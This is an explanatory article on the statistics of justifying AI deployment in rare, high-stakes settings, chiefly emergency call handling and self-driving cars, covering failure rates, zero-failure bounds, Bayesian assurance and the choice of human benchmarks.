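# Statistical standards for deploying AI in rare, high-stakes decisions

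## How an emergency call is handled, and what a failure rate measures

Statistical standards for deployment are the rules an emergency service, hospital or regulator uses to decide whether an AI system's record justifies its use. They are hardest to apply where failures are rare and can kill, because a system may run for months without a visible error and still be worse than the people it assists or replaces. This is true of emergency call handling, where few calls are life-threatening but misjudging one that is can lead to a death within minutes. Automated driving raises the same difficulty, though it has a longer record, measured in miles driven.

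Call centres are already using or considering AI, although the question is still open. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of centres answering 911, the US emergency number, are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 people who work in the field. That figure includes both centres that rely on a system every day and centres that are only evaluating one. Research is much more limited. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for studies published since 2021 and found 18 that qualified. Two were randomised trials. Eleven built a model and tested it on past records, and none of those eleven reported a test on independent data.

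### From the ring to the ambulance

Answer time runs from when a call arrives at the centre to when the caller and call-taker can speak to each other. NENA, the US professional association for 911, requires centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95% within 20. Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards* gives the wording and the order of answering: 911 lines first, then non-emergency lines, then internal ones. These times are based more on convention than on research. An NFPA Journal article (2023) on the fire service's parallel standard noted that few centres seem able to meet it and that no scientific evidence shows the specific figures to be vital.

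The next steps differ by country. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* (Hardeland, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) describes those in Copenhagen. The number 112 connects to a primary call centre, where a call-taker locates the address and works out whether the caller needs police, fire or medical help. Medical calls go on to a second centre, where a nurse or paramedic confirms the address and uses a symptom index to question the caller, including about whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. The dispatcher uses the answers to assign a priority, from 1 (most urgent) to 3 (non-emergency ambulance runs), and sends a matching response. If the dispatcher suspects cardiac arrest, the call continues, because someone at the scene can start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance arrives. In the calls reviewed from Copenhagen,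 Stockholm and Oslo, the median time to the first chest compression ranged from 2 minutes 35 seconds to 3 minutes 50 seconds.

Police dispatch has the same basic structure. In Los Angeles, according to LAPD's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026), a primary operator answers the 911 line and transfers non-emergency calls, such as those about a loud radio or a car alarm, to a second queue. Operators on the second queue must answer any waiting 911 call before returning to that queue.

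A call can be delayed after it is answered as well as before. NFPA Journal described a study in which centres that followed no time standard took an average of nearly 7 minutes to process a call, compared with 1 minute 18 seconds in centres that followed one. Centres that adopt a standard may well be better run or better staffed in other ways, so the standard probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

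Centres usually cite staffing as their reason for bringing software into this chain. Fortune's *Why is America's 911 system still running on decades-old infrastructure* (2025) put the average vacancy rate in US centres at about 25%, with half the posts empty in some communities. Replacements come slowly because a new call-taker may need up to 720 hours of instruction, according to *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026). Understaffing delays answers to callers. In Los Angeles, LAPD calculates that it needs 100 operators over 24 hours to meet the 15-second target. On 14 August 2025 it had 28 assigned to the 911 line and answered 44% of calls in time. Ten days earlier, with 34 operators and slightly fewer calls, it answered 65% in time.

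### Where AI enters, and what can go wrong there

In news reports, AI most often enters emergency call handling through the non-emergency line. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes software that has answered the county's line since March 2026. It gives information, transfers callers to other agencies, and sends emergencies and calls it cannot classify to the 911 queue. The same operators staff both lines, so each noise complaint the software handles gives them more time for 911 calls. The dangerous failure is a missed emergency, in which someone calls the non-emergency line with a real emergency and gets a web link. A false alarm does little harm by comparison, since it only adds one call to the 911 queue.

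Software can also handle duplicate reports, which can number in the dozens after a large crash or a building collapse. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a system that draws a boundary around the busiest location, plays a recorded safety message to callers inside it and routes callers outside it to a person. New Orleans uses AI within such boundaries when all its call-takers are busy. Missing a duplicate only wastes a minute of a call-taker's time, so the more serious error is to mistake an unrelated emergency inside the boundary for a duplicate, such as a heart attack one street from the crash.

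Software can prompt the call-taker during an emergency call. One tool being tested in Snohomish County, Washington, takes notes and suggests questions suited to the type of emergency, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower tool in Copenhagen, a model that recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from the conversation so far and can alert the dispatcher on screen once the probability passes a threshold. If the alert is late or missing, the patient may lose minutes of CPR. A false alert may send an ambulance that someone else needs, and Lee and colleagues warn that a steady run of false alerts makes dispatchers pay less attention to the true ones.

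Software can also rank patients when there are too few ambulances, and its typical failure is assigning the wrong priority. *Under-triage* means giving an urgent case a lower priority than it needs, and *over-triage* means giving a case a higher priority than it needs. Lee and colleagues report a test by Wang and co-workers in which a model classified 60.8% of cases correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model over-triaged far less often (31.1% against 45.7%) but under-triaged somewhat more often (8.1% against 6.7%). Per thousand cases, that is about 146 fewer patients ranked too high and 14 more ranked too low. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but whether the model is an improvement depends on how many needless urgent responses it must prevent to justify leaving one more urgent patient waiting.

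The last entry point comes after the caller has hung up. Chen and Ma write that supervisors manually review fewer than 10% of calls. The LAPD's list of tools it might buy includes software that could check nearly all calls. In Nashville, Chen and Ma's checker agreed with expert assessments 94.3–95.9% of the time across 1,244 real calls. An error at this stage harms nobody on the line, but it distorts the count of everyone else's errors, which is serious for anyone who relies on that count.

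### One table, several rates

A *failure rate* is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of activity in which they could have occurred, measured in calls, miles, hours or patients. Choosing which exposure to divide by is the difficult part. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 calls, for example, 700 are life-threatening, and a system should raise an alarm for those 700 and stay silent for the rest.

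| | Life-threatening | Not life-threatening | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 630 | 1,986 | 2,616 |
| No alarm | 70 | 97,314 | 97,384 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

The system misses 70 emergencies, a failure rate of 0.07% over all calls. Over the *at-risk cases*, the calls in which a severe failure was possible, the rate is 70 out of 700, or 10%. A vendor could accurately report either rate, but only the larger one is useful to someone in cardiac arrest, because it measures how likely the system is to miss an emergency.

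*Sensitivity* is the share of true emergencies that the system recognises, here 630 of 700, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly leaves alone, here 97,314 of 99,300, or 98%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that turn out to be true emergencies: 630 of 2,616, about 24%. So three alarms in four are false, although the system is right about 98% of the harmless calls. Harmless calls outnumber the others by about 142 to 1, and 2% of a very large number is still a lot of calls. In general,

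positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of calls that are life-threatening. Move the same system to a quieter line with only 70 emergencies in 100,000 calls, and the positive predictive value drops to about 3% with no change in the system at all. (This supposes that sensitivity and specificity survive the move. They may not, since people who ring a non-emergency number with an emergency may describe it differently.)

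A system that never raises an alarm is right about all 99,300 harmless calls and wrong about the other 700, so it is 99.3% accurate. Its sensitivity is zero because it misses every emergency. The working system in the table gets 97,944 calls right, which makes it 97.9% accurate, so anyone who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the one that never raises an alarm.

All these rates come from a finite number of cases, and luck plays a part in them. The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. For 70 misses in 700 emergencies it is about 12%. For 7 misses in 70 the observed rate is the same 10%, but the upper bound is about 18%. The harmless calls do not enter the calculation, however many there are. (With no failures at all in n independent cases, the bound is roughly 3/n.)

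Real calls in Copenhagen are much like the invented ones. Blomberg and colleagues matched 169,049 calls with the Danish register of cardiac arrests and found 1,110 arrests, about 0.7%. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 97.4% and a positive predictive value of 17.8%. The dispatchers scored 77.5%, 99.6% and 55.8%, so they missed more arrests but raised far fewer false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that obeying every alert in their trial would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, a rise of 2.7% in such urgent dispatches. That is about 28 extra urgent runs for each extra arrest recognised. Many people would gladly accept that in a city with ambulances to spare, but hesitate in a city without them.

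### What an argument for deployment has to supply

Justifying deployment with numbers like these requires a definition of failure, a count of the cases in which that failure could have occurred, a benchmark measured on comparable cases, and an account of what happens after an error.

The failure rate depends heavily on how recognition is defined. Hardeland and colleagues counted an arrest as recognised if the dispatcher indicated at any point in the call that someone should perform CPR. They also cite a suggested goal of recognition within one minute. If that goal were the definition, about three quarters of the arrests that Stockholm's dispatchers recognised would count as failures, because only the fastest quarter were recognised within about a minute.

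To count at-risk cases, a centre has to find out what happened after each call. Copenhagen could do this because Denmark keeps a register of cardiac arrests. A centre that wants to count missed strokes or assaults needs a similar record. Calls can also drop out before anyone counts them. LAPD received 2,948,076 calls to 911 in 2024 and answered 2,400,789. Most of the roughly 547,000 unanswered callers presumably hung up, and some of those may have been in danger. In Copenhagen, the model processed only 74.7% of the calls received during the trial because of downtime, so its sensitivity of 85.0% applies only to the hours when it was running.

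Even with good records, the choice of cases can change the result substantially. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all 1,110 cardiac arrests, but in the trial's control group, where they saw no alerts, they recognised 304 of 336, or 90.5%. The rate was higher because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, not because the dispatchers had improved. The arrests that the model misses are presumably often the ones that people miss too.

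This matters for the *comparison benchmark*, the failure rate (usually that of people doing the same work) that the system is compared with. Hardeland and colleagues looked at arrests in which nobody had begun CPR before the call, and found that dispatchers recognised 71% of them in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, although all three cities used versions of the same index. A model with 85% sensitivity would recognise a larger share of arrests than dispatchers in Copenhagen and Stockholm but a much smaller share than those in Oslo, if the cases were comparable, which they only roughly are. Oslo had trained its staff specifically on cardiac arrest a year and a half earlier, and its dispatchers asked about abnormal breathing in 98% of calls, against 34% in Copenhagen and 7% in Stockholm. Hardeland and colleagues think this difference in questioning might be the main reason for the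 gap. If they are right, "better than our current dispatchers" is a low bar in a centre that could improve its own performance by asking about abnormal breathing more often.

The harm from a missed emergency can vary greatly with the software's role in the call. When the Copenhagen model fails to flag a cardiac arrest, a nurse or paramedic is still listening and may recognise it unaided. When software alone answers the line and sends the caller elsewhere, nobody hears the problem unless the caller rings back. Lee and colleagues call for fallback procedures for low-confidence predictions, incomplete audio, system interruptions and disagreement between dispatcher and model. San Diego has one such procedure, which transfers unclear calls to the 911 queue, but it doesn't catch an emergency that the software confidently classifies as a noise complaint.

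## What a record with no failures can prove

Suppose a county's software on a non-emergency line has handled 3,000 calls, and nobody has found one in which it turned away an emergency. The county needs an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the obvious estimate of zero, because a system that turns away one emergency in a hundred can also have a clean record for a while.

### The rule of three

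Let p be the chance of failure in each case. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

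p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 clean cases, the approximation gives 0.58%, which is very close to the exact answer of 0.57%.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

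The n in the formula is the number of at-risk cases, which here are the emergencies. If 0.7% of the county's 3,000 calls were emergencies (the share of cardiac arrests among emergency calls in Copenhagen), the software handled about 21 emergencies. The county can say that missed emergencies make up at most 0.1% of all calls, but it can't rule out that the software misses 13% of emergencies.

A few failures do not make the calculation much harder. When failures are rare and cases are many, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np, and the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

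e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!).

Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for m gives 3.00 for no failures, which is the rule of three again, and 4.74 for one failure. The number of cases needed is m divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

| Failures observed | m | Cases to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.00 million |
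| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 47,400 | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 77,500 | 7.75 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10,510 | 105,100 | 10.51 million |

One failure doesn't necessarily rule out a claim, because it raises the number of cases needed by a little under 60%. The claimed failure rate matters much more. In Copenhagen about one call in 152 was a cardiac arrest, so collecting 3,000 arrests would take about 457,000 calls. Collecting 30,000 would take 4.6 million, 27 times as many as Blomberg and colleagues matched with the register.

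A cardiac-arrest detector like Copenhagen's fails often enough that a few hundred arrests give a useful estimate of its failure rate. These large numbers are needed for failures that should almost never happen, such as sending a web link to someone who cannot breathe.

Demanding a clean record also turns away many good systems. A test of 3,000 cases with no failures allowed is sized so that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing. A system with half that failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A centre that insists on zero failures therefore needs a system that is either lucky or much better than its stated requirement.

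### Miles without a death

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its benchmark is the death rate on American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show that its rate is no higher than the benchmark. It also calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. It repeats the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

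| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without failure, to bound the rate at the benchmark | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

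The rule of three gives the figure of 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A record of that length with no deaths would show that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers, but not whether they are safer or by how much.

Showing a 20% improvement takes about forty times as many miles because the two rates are so close. Over 11.3 billion miles, drivers at the benchmark rate would cause about 124 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 (its square root) either way by chance, so the gap of 25 deaths is about two and a half times the chance variation. That is just enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which is called 80% *power*. With 5 billion miles, the power drops to 50%. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the distance needed would rise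 to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

They also converted the miles into time, assuming 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and the 11 billion would take 518. These times depend on the size of the fleet, and with 3,000 cars on the same schedule they fall to about five months and 17 years. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" is therefore strongest for the case they mainly addressed, proving a low death rate before release with a small test fleet.

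Their figures for the miles needed are too low in one respect, because they don't allow for uncertainty in the human death rate. They treat that rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of aircraft software had met the same problem in a more extreme form more than twenty years earlier. The requirement they quoted most often was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could cause one.

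In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so one copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

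Software improves as engineers find and fix its faults, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating that improvement instead of waiting, using data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after engineers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. On that trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

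Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows down like this because engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

Their own argument starts from a clean record. If software has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the observer had no prior knowledge about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is

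t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. Someone who wants a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe before the test begins that the system can run for a million hours without failing.

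A maker's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again started from ignorance, its expected chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance of failure on the eleventh. This estimate also assumes that the eleventh product resembles the first ten, which is hard to establish for software.

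These arguments have had some influence on engineering practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

But they do not transfer directly to emergency calls. In a 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the strength of the claim. In 1993 they had already mentioned robotic surgery as a task in which people fail so frequently that even a moderately dependable machine would often reduce the risk. Recognising cardiac arrest by telephone is arguably another such task, since dispatchers in Copenhagen missed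 more than a fifth of arrests.

Butler and Finelli also found that a system may be testable after all if it receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.3 years instead of a million. They doubted that this would help with real-time control software, where inputs arrive many times a second. Call-handling software is a better candidate, because a computer can replay recorded calls much faster than people make them. But replaying the same recordings adds no evidence, so testing is limited by the number of different recorded emergencies with known outcomes.

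### Adding operation to earlier confidence

Even if a clean record proves little by itself, it may add to confidence that people already had before operation. In the Bayesian approach, an assessor gives the unknown failure rate a probability distribution before the test (the *prior*) and uses the test results to update it (to the *posterior*). Unlike the rule of three, this yields a probability that the rate lies below a given bound.

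It is hard to find a prior that anyone can defend. An engineer might have good reason to say "I'm 90% confident that we met our target", but hardly anyone can justify a complete probability curve over every possible failure rate. The shape of that curve would matter little if there were thousands of failures, because the data would outweigh it, but with one failure or none it can determine the result.

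Researchers at City, University of London, Strigini among them, have worked on a way round this, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can support. The mathematics then searches through every prior consistent with those beliefs and picks the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars with these assumptions:

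- The assessor has confidence θ, before road testing, that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- The rate cannot be lower than some tiny floor (they used 10⁻¹⁵ per mile), because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst on a motorway.
- Every mile carries the same chance of a death, independently of every other mile.

For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior turns out to be simple. It gives probability θ to a car that only just meets the goal and the remaining 1 − θ to a car that is only just worse than the bound p that the assessor wants to prove. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

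θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In their example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the assessor only has to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the developers' goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

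A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts at 90% needs the clean miles to multiply the odds by only about 2.1 to reach 95%. An assessor who starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, needs them to multiply the odds by 171, and one who starts at 95% needs no miles. In the favourable example, then, most of the confidence was there before the car reached the road, and the reduction of 206 million miles is only as well justified as the initial 90%.

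Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system could provide grounds for prior beliefs about the car's safety. The backup would bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. But the researchers consider it an unsolved problem to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety that people now want from cars. A call centre could try something similar with a fixed rule that transfers callers to a person whenever they say "not breathing". Engineers could check that the rule works, but not that callers will use those words.

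The method is also strict in ways that the headline example doesn't show. No number of failure-free miles can support a bound below the goal ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one. A single death also greatly increases the mileage required. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, conservative Bayesian inference needs 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while the Poisson method above needs 1.15 billion.

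### When one failure outweighs a clean record

The factors of 2.1 and 171 by which the record has to multiply the odds are *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is the chance of a result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another, so it measures the strength of the evidence separately from anyone's prior belief. In a July 2026 paper, Kaur used it to work out how much evidence a clean evaluation of an AI model provides. Her subject is tests that try to provoke harmful output, but the same statistics apply to missed emergencies.

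She compares a system that has an unacceptable failure rate with one that has half that rate. For n independent cases without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n.

A run of 520 cases without a failure is 0.77 times as likely if the system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 2,000. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Someone who began with even odds that the system had the higher rate would still think there was a 43% chance of that after 520 clean cases. Exactly one failure in the 520 cases would be stronger evidence, because the ratio would be 1.54 and the same person would move from 50% to 61%.

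How much a record with no failures can prove depends on how rare the failure is. The table gives Kaur's results for 520 cases as the factor by which each shifts the odds.

| Failure rate of the worse system | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards the better system | 6.8 times towards the better system |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards the better system | 1.8 times towards the better system |
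| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards the better system | 1.5 times towards the worse system |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards the better system | 1.95 times towards the worse system |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times towards the better system | 1.99 times towards the worse system |

In the top row, a single failure counts in the system's favour, because a system that fails once in 100 cases should fail about five times in 520. In the bottom row, a clean record hardly distinguishes the two systems, because both would almost certainly have produced one.

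The two kinds of evidence are equally strong at a failure rate of approximately

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

where r is the better system's rate as a share of the worse one's. For 520 cases and r = 0.5 this is 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean record. With 100,000 cases the crossing point falls to about 7 in a million, so a larger test makes the absence of failures worth citing for rarer kinds of failure.

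Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The crossing point depends on which two systems one compares. If the better system fails a tenth as often as the worse one, instead of half as often, then at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the single failure shifts the odds more than sixfold and the clean record only 1.6-fold. A confirmed failure also settles whether the failure can happen, which no clean record can do.

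The strength of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers approving a bad system 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one, and starts with even odds. Kaur's formula then requires a clean record long enough to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 9,204 cases for a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The 3,000 cases that satisfy the rule of three at the 1 in 1,000 limit shift the odds by a factor of only about 4.5, because a system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing and one with half that failure rate has a 22% chance.

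### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, that the system and its conditions stay the same, and that someone notices every failure. None of these assumptions is quite true of a working call centre.

Calls are not independent when they share a cause. If a motorway crash brings in 25 calls, software that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the others too, so they provide less evidence than 25 unrelated calls would. The usual correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. In one of her examples, clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4, so 3,000 cases without a failure count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Ignoring this clustering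 makes the bound too low, so the system looks safer than the evidence supports. The error can be very large if the assessor chooses the wrong unit. For example, counting each of the Copenhagen model's second-by-second estimates as a case would turn one five-minute call into 300 cases.

Assessors can draw conclusions from test results without assuming that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to results that may be correlated. An assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent can include the remaining doubt in the analysis and see whether it makes a significant difference.

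A change to the system can bias the bound in either direction. If updates have improved the software, the bound based on the old record is too high. If an update has introduced a fault, the bound is too low, and the earlier record can't be used to detect this. The second error is more dangerous because, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The strictest answer is to start counting again after every update. Three thousand emergencies without a failure, spread evenly over twelve monthly versions, leave 250 for each version, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 1.2%. But a supplier that also restarts after every failure, and publishes only the latest count, will always show a clean record.

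Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, looked for a middle course between keeping the old record and discarding it. In their example, a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier calculation, and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it has to drive 170 million, far more than the original car needed, because the assessor had a strong belief that the original car had met its goal but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

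The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, because a system's failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in. Software engineers call the mix of inputs a system receives in use its *operational profile*. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a probability distribution over the possible inputs. The old bound is too low if the new mix is harder than the old one, and too high if it is easier.

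Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of cases places no upper bound on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. For example, software might lose one in ten emergency callers who speak a certain language, and nobody else. If speakers of that language make up 1% of emergency callers, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, low enough to be compatible with 3,000 clean cases. In a district where they make up 30%, the failure rate is 3%.

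Failures that nobody notices always make the bound too low. If people detect only a share d of the failures, the rate they can observe is pd, so the rule of three gives

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If only half of the failures are detected, the true bound is twice the calculated one, and if only a tenth are, it is ten times as high. On a non-emergency line, d, the share of failures detected, could easily be small. A caller whom the software sends away may ring 911, drive to hospital or die at home, and the record will show no failure unless somebody links that outcome to the first call. More testing doesn't solve this problem. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt about whether the checking program detects failures had become more important.

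Missing reports can also distort the human benchmark, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures omit 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. If a developer records every crash its own cars have, however minor, and compares their crash rate with the official human rate, its cars will look worse than they are.

These errors multiply when they occur together. If a service has handled 3,000 emergencies without a known failure, but has the clustering in Kaur's example and learns of only half its failures, the bound is 3.4 × 2 = 6.8 times as high. The record then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 150, rather than 1 in 1,000, even if neither the software nor its callers have changed.

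## Choosing the standard a system must meet

With an upper bound, we know how bad a system can be, but not whether that is good enough. Two people who accept every number in the system's record may still disagree about deploying it because they are comparing it with different standards.

### Five standards and one call centre

A hypothetical call centre receives 1,000 calls a year about life-threatening emergencies. Its call-takers give 100 of them too low a priority, a miss rate of 10%. Call-takers who are rested, fully trained and following the script miss 7%, and the best centre in the country misses 4%. Most callers get an answer within 15 seconds, but 100 of the 1,000 wait more than two minutes because of queues at busy times.

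A supplier offers software that answers every call immediately. The basic version misses 12% of life-threatening calls and an improved version misses 8%. For simplicity, suppose everyone knows these rates exactly and the software raises no more false alarms than the staff do.

| Standard | What it allows per 1,000 life-threatening calls | Basic version (120 misses) | Improved version (80 misses) |
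|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum, here 5% | 50 misses | Reject | Reject |
| Average call-taker | 100 misses | Reject | Approve |
| Careful and competent call-taker | 70 misses | Reject | Reject |
| Best current practice | 40 misses | Reject | Reject |
| Service without the software | Harm of 100 misses and 100 long waits | Depends on the harm of waiting | Approve |

The fixed maximum would also close the centre, because the staff there miss twice as many calls as the limit allows. The advantage of a fixed maximum is that it doesn't loosen when the human service gets worse.

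The average call-taker is the easiest benchmark to measure, but that average includes people at the end of a double shift. A caller who would have reached a rested, well-trained call-taker is slightly worse off with the improved version (8% against 7%). Best current practice is a stricter standard still, and a county that can't hire the best centre's staff may be unable to meet it. Even then, the gap between 10% and 4% suggests how much training might achieve, as Oslo's lead over Copenhagen did.

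The last standard also accounts for waiting times. Let w be the harm of a long wait as a share of the harm of a miss. A year without the software does as much harm as 100 + 100w misses, and a year with the basic version does as much harm as 120. The basic version is therefore better if w is above 0.2. A value that high seems likely for a cardiac arrest, where nobody may start CPR until the call-taker answers, and less likely for a broken hip.

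The result also depends on which alternatives the county compares. If it could hire enough people to cut the long waits from 100 to 10, the combined harm without the software would be equivalent to at most 110 misses, and the basic version would be the worse choice even if a long wait were as bad as a miss. So this standard is easiest to pass where the existing service is most neglected. The county could also give the basic version only the 100 callers who would otherwise wait more than two minutes. It would miss about 12 among them, where the staff would miss 10, but it would remove all the long waits. That would make it the better choice if w were above 0.02.

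### How existing rules choose

Aviation sets a fixed maximum probability for catastrophic failures. Under the European rules for large aeroplanes, as reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), a catastrophic failure condition may have an average probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, divided by an assumed 100 or so failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The limit therefore depends on a round-number guess at how many such conditions there are. The rules also require designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is.

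A fixed maximum failure rate suits aircraft systems partly because many of them do work that no person could do, so there is no human failure rate to compare them with. People already handle emergency calls, and their failure rate is far higher than an aviation target would allow.

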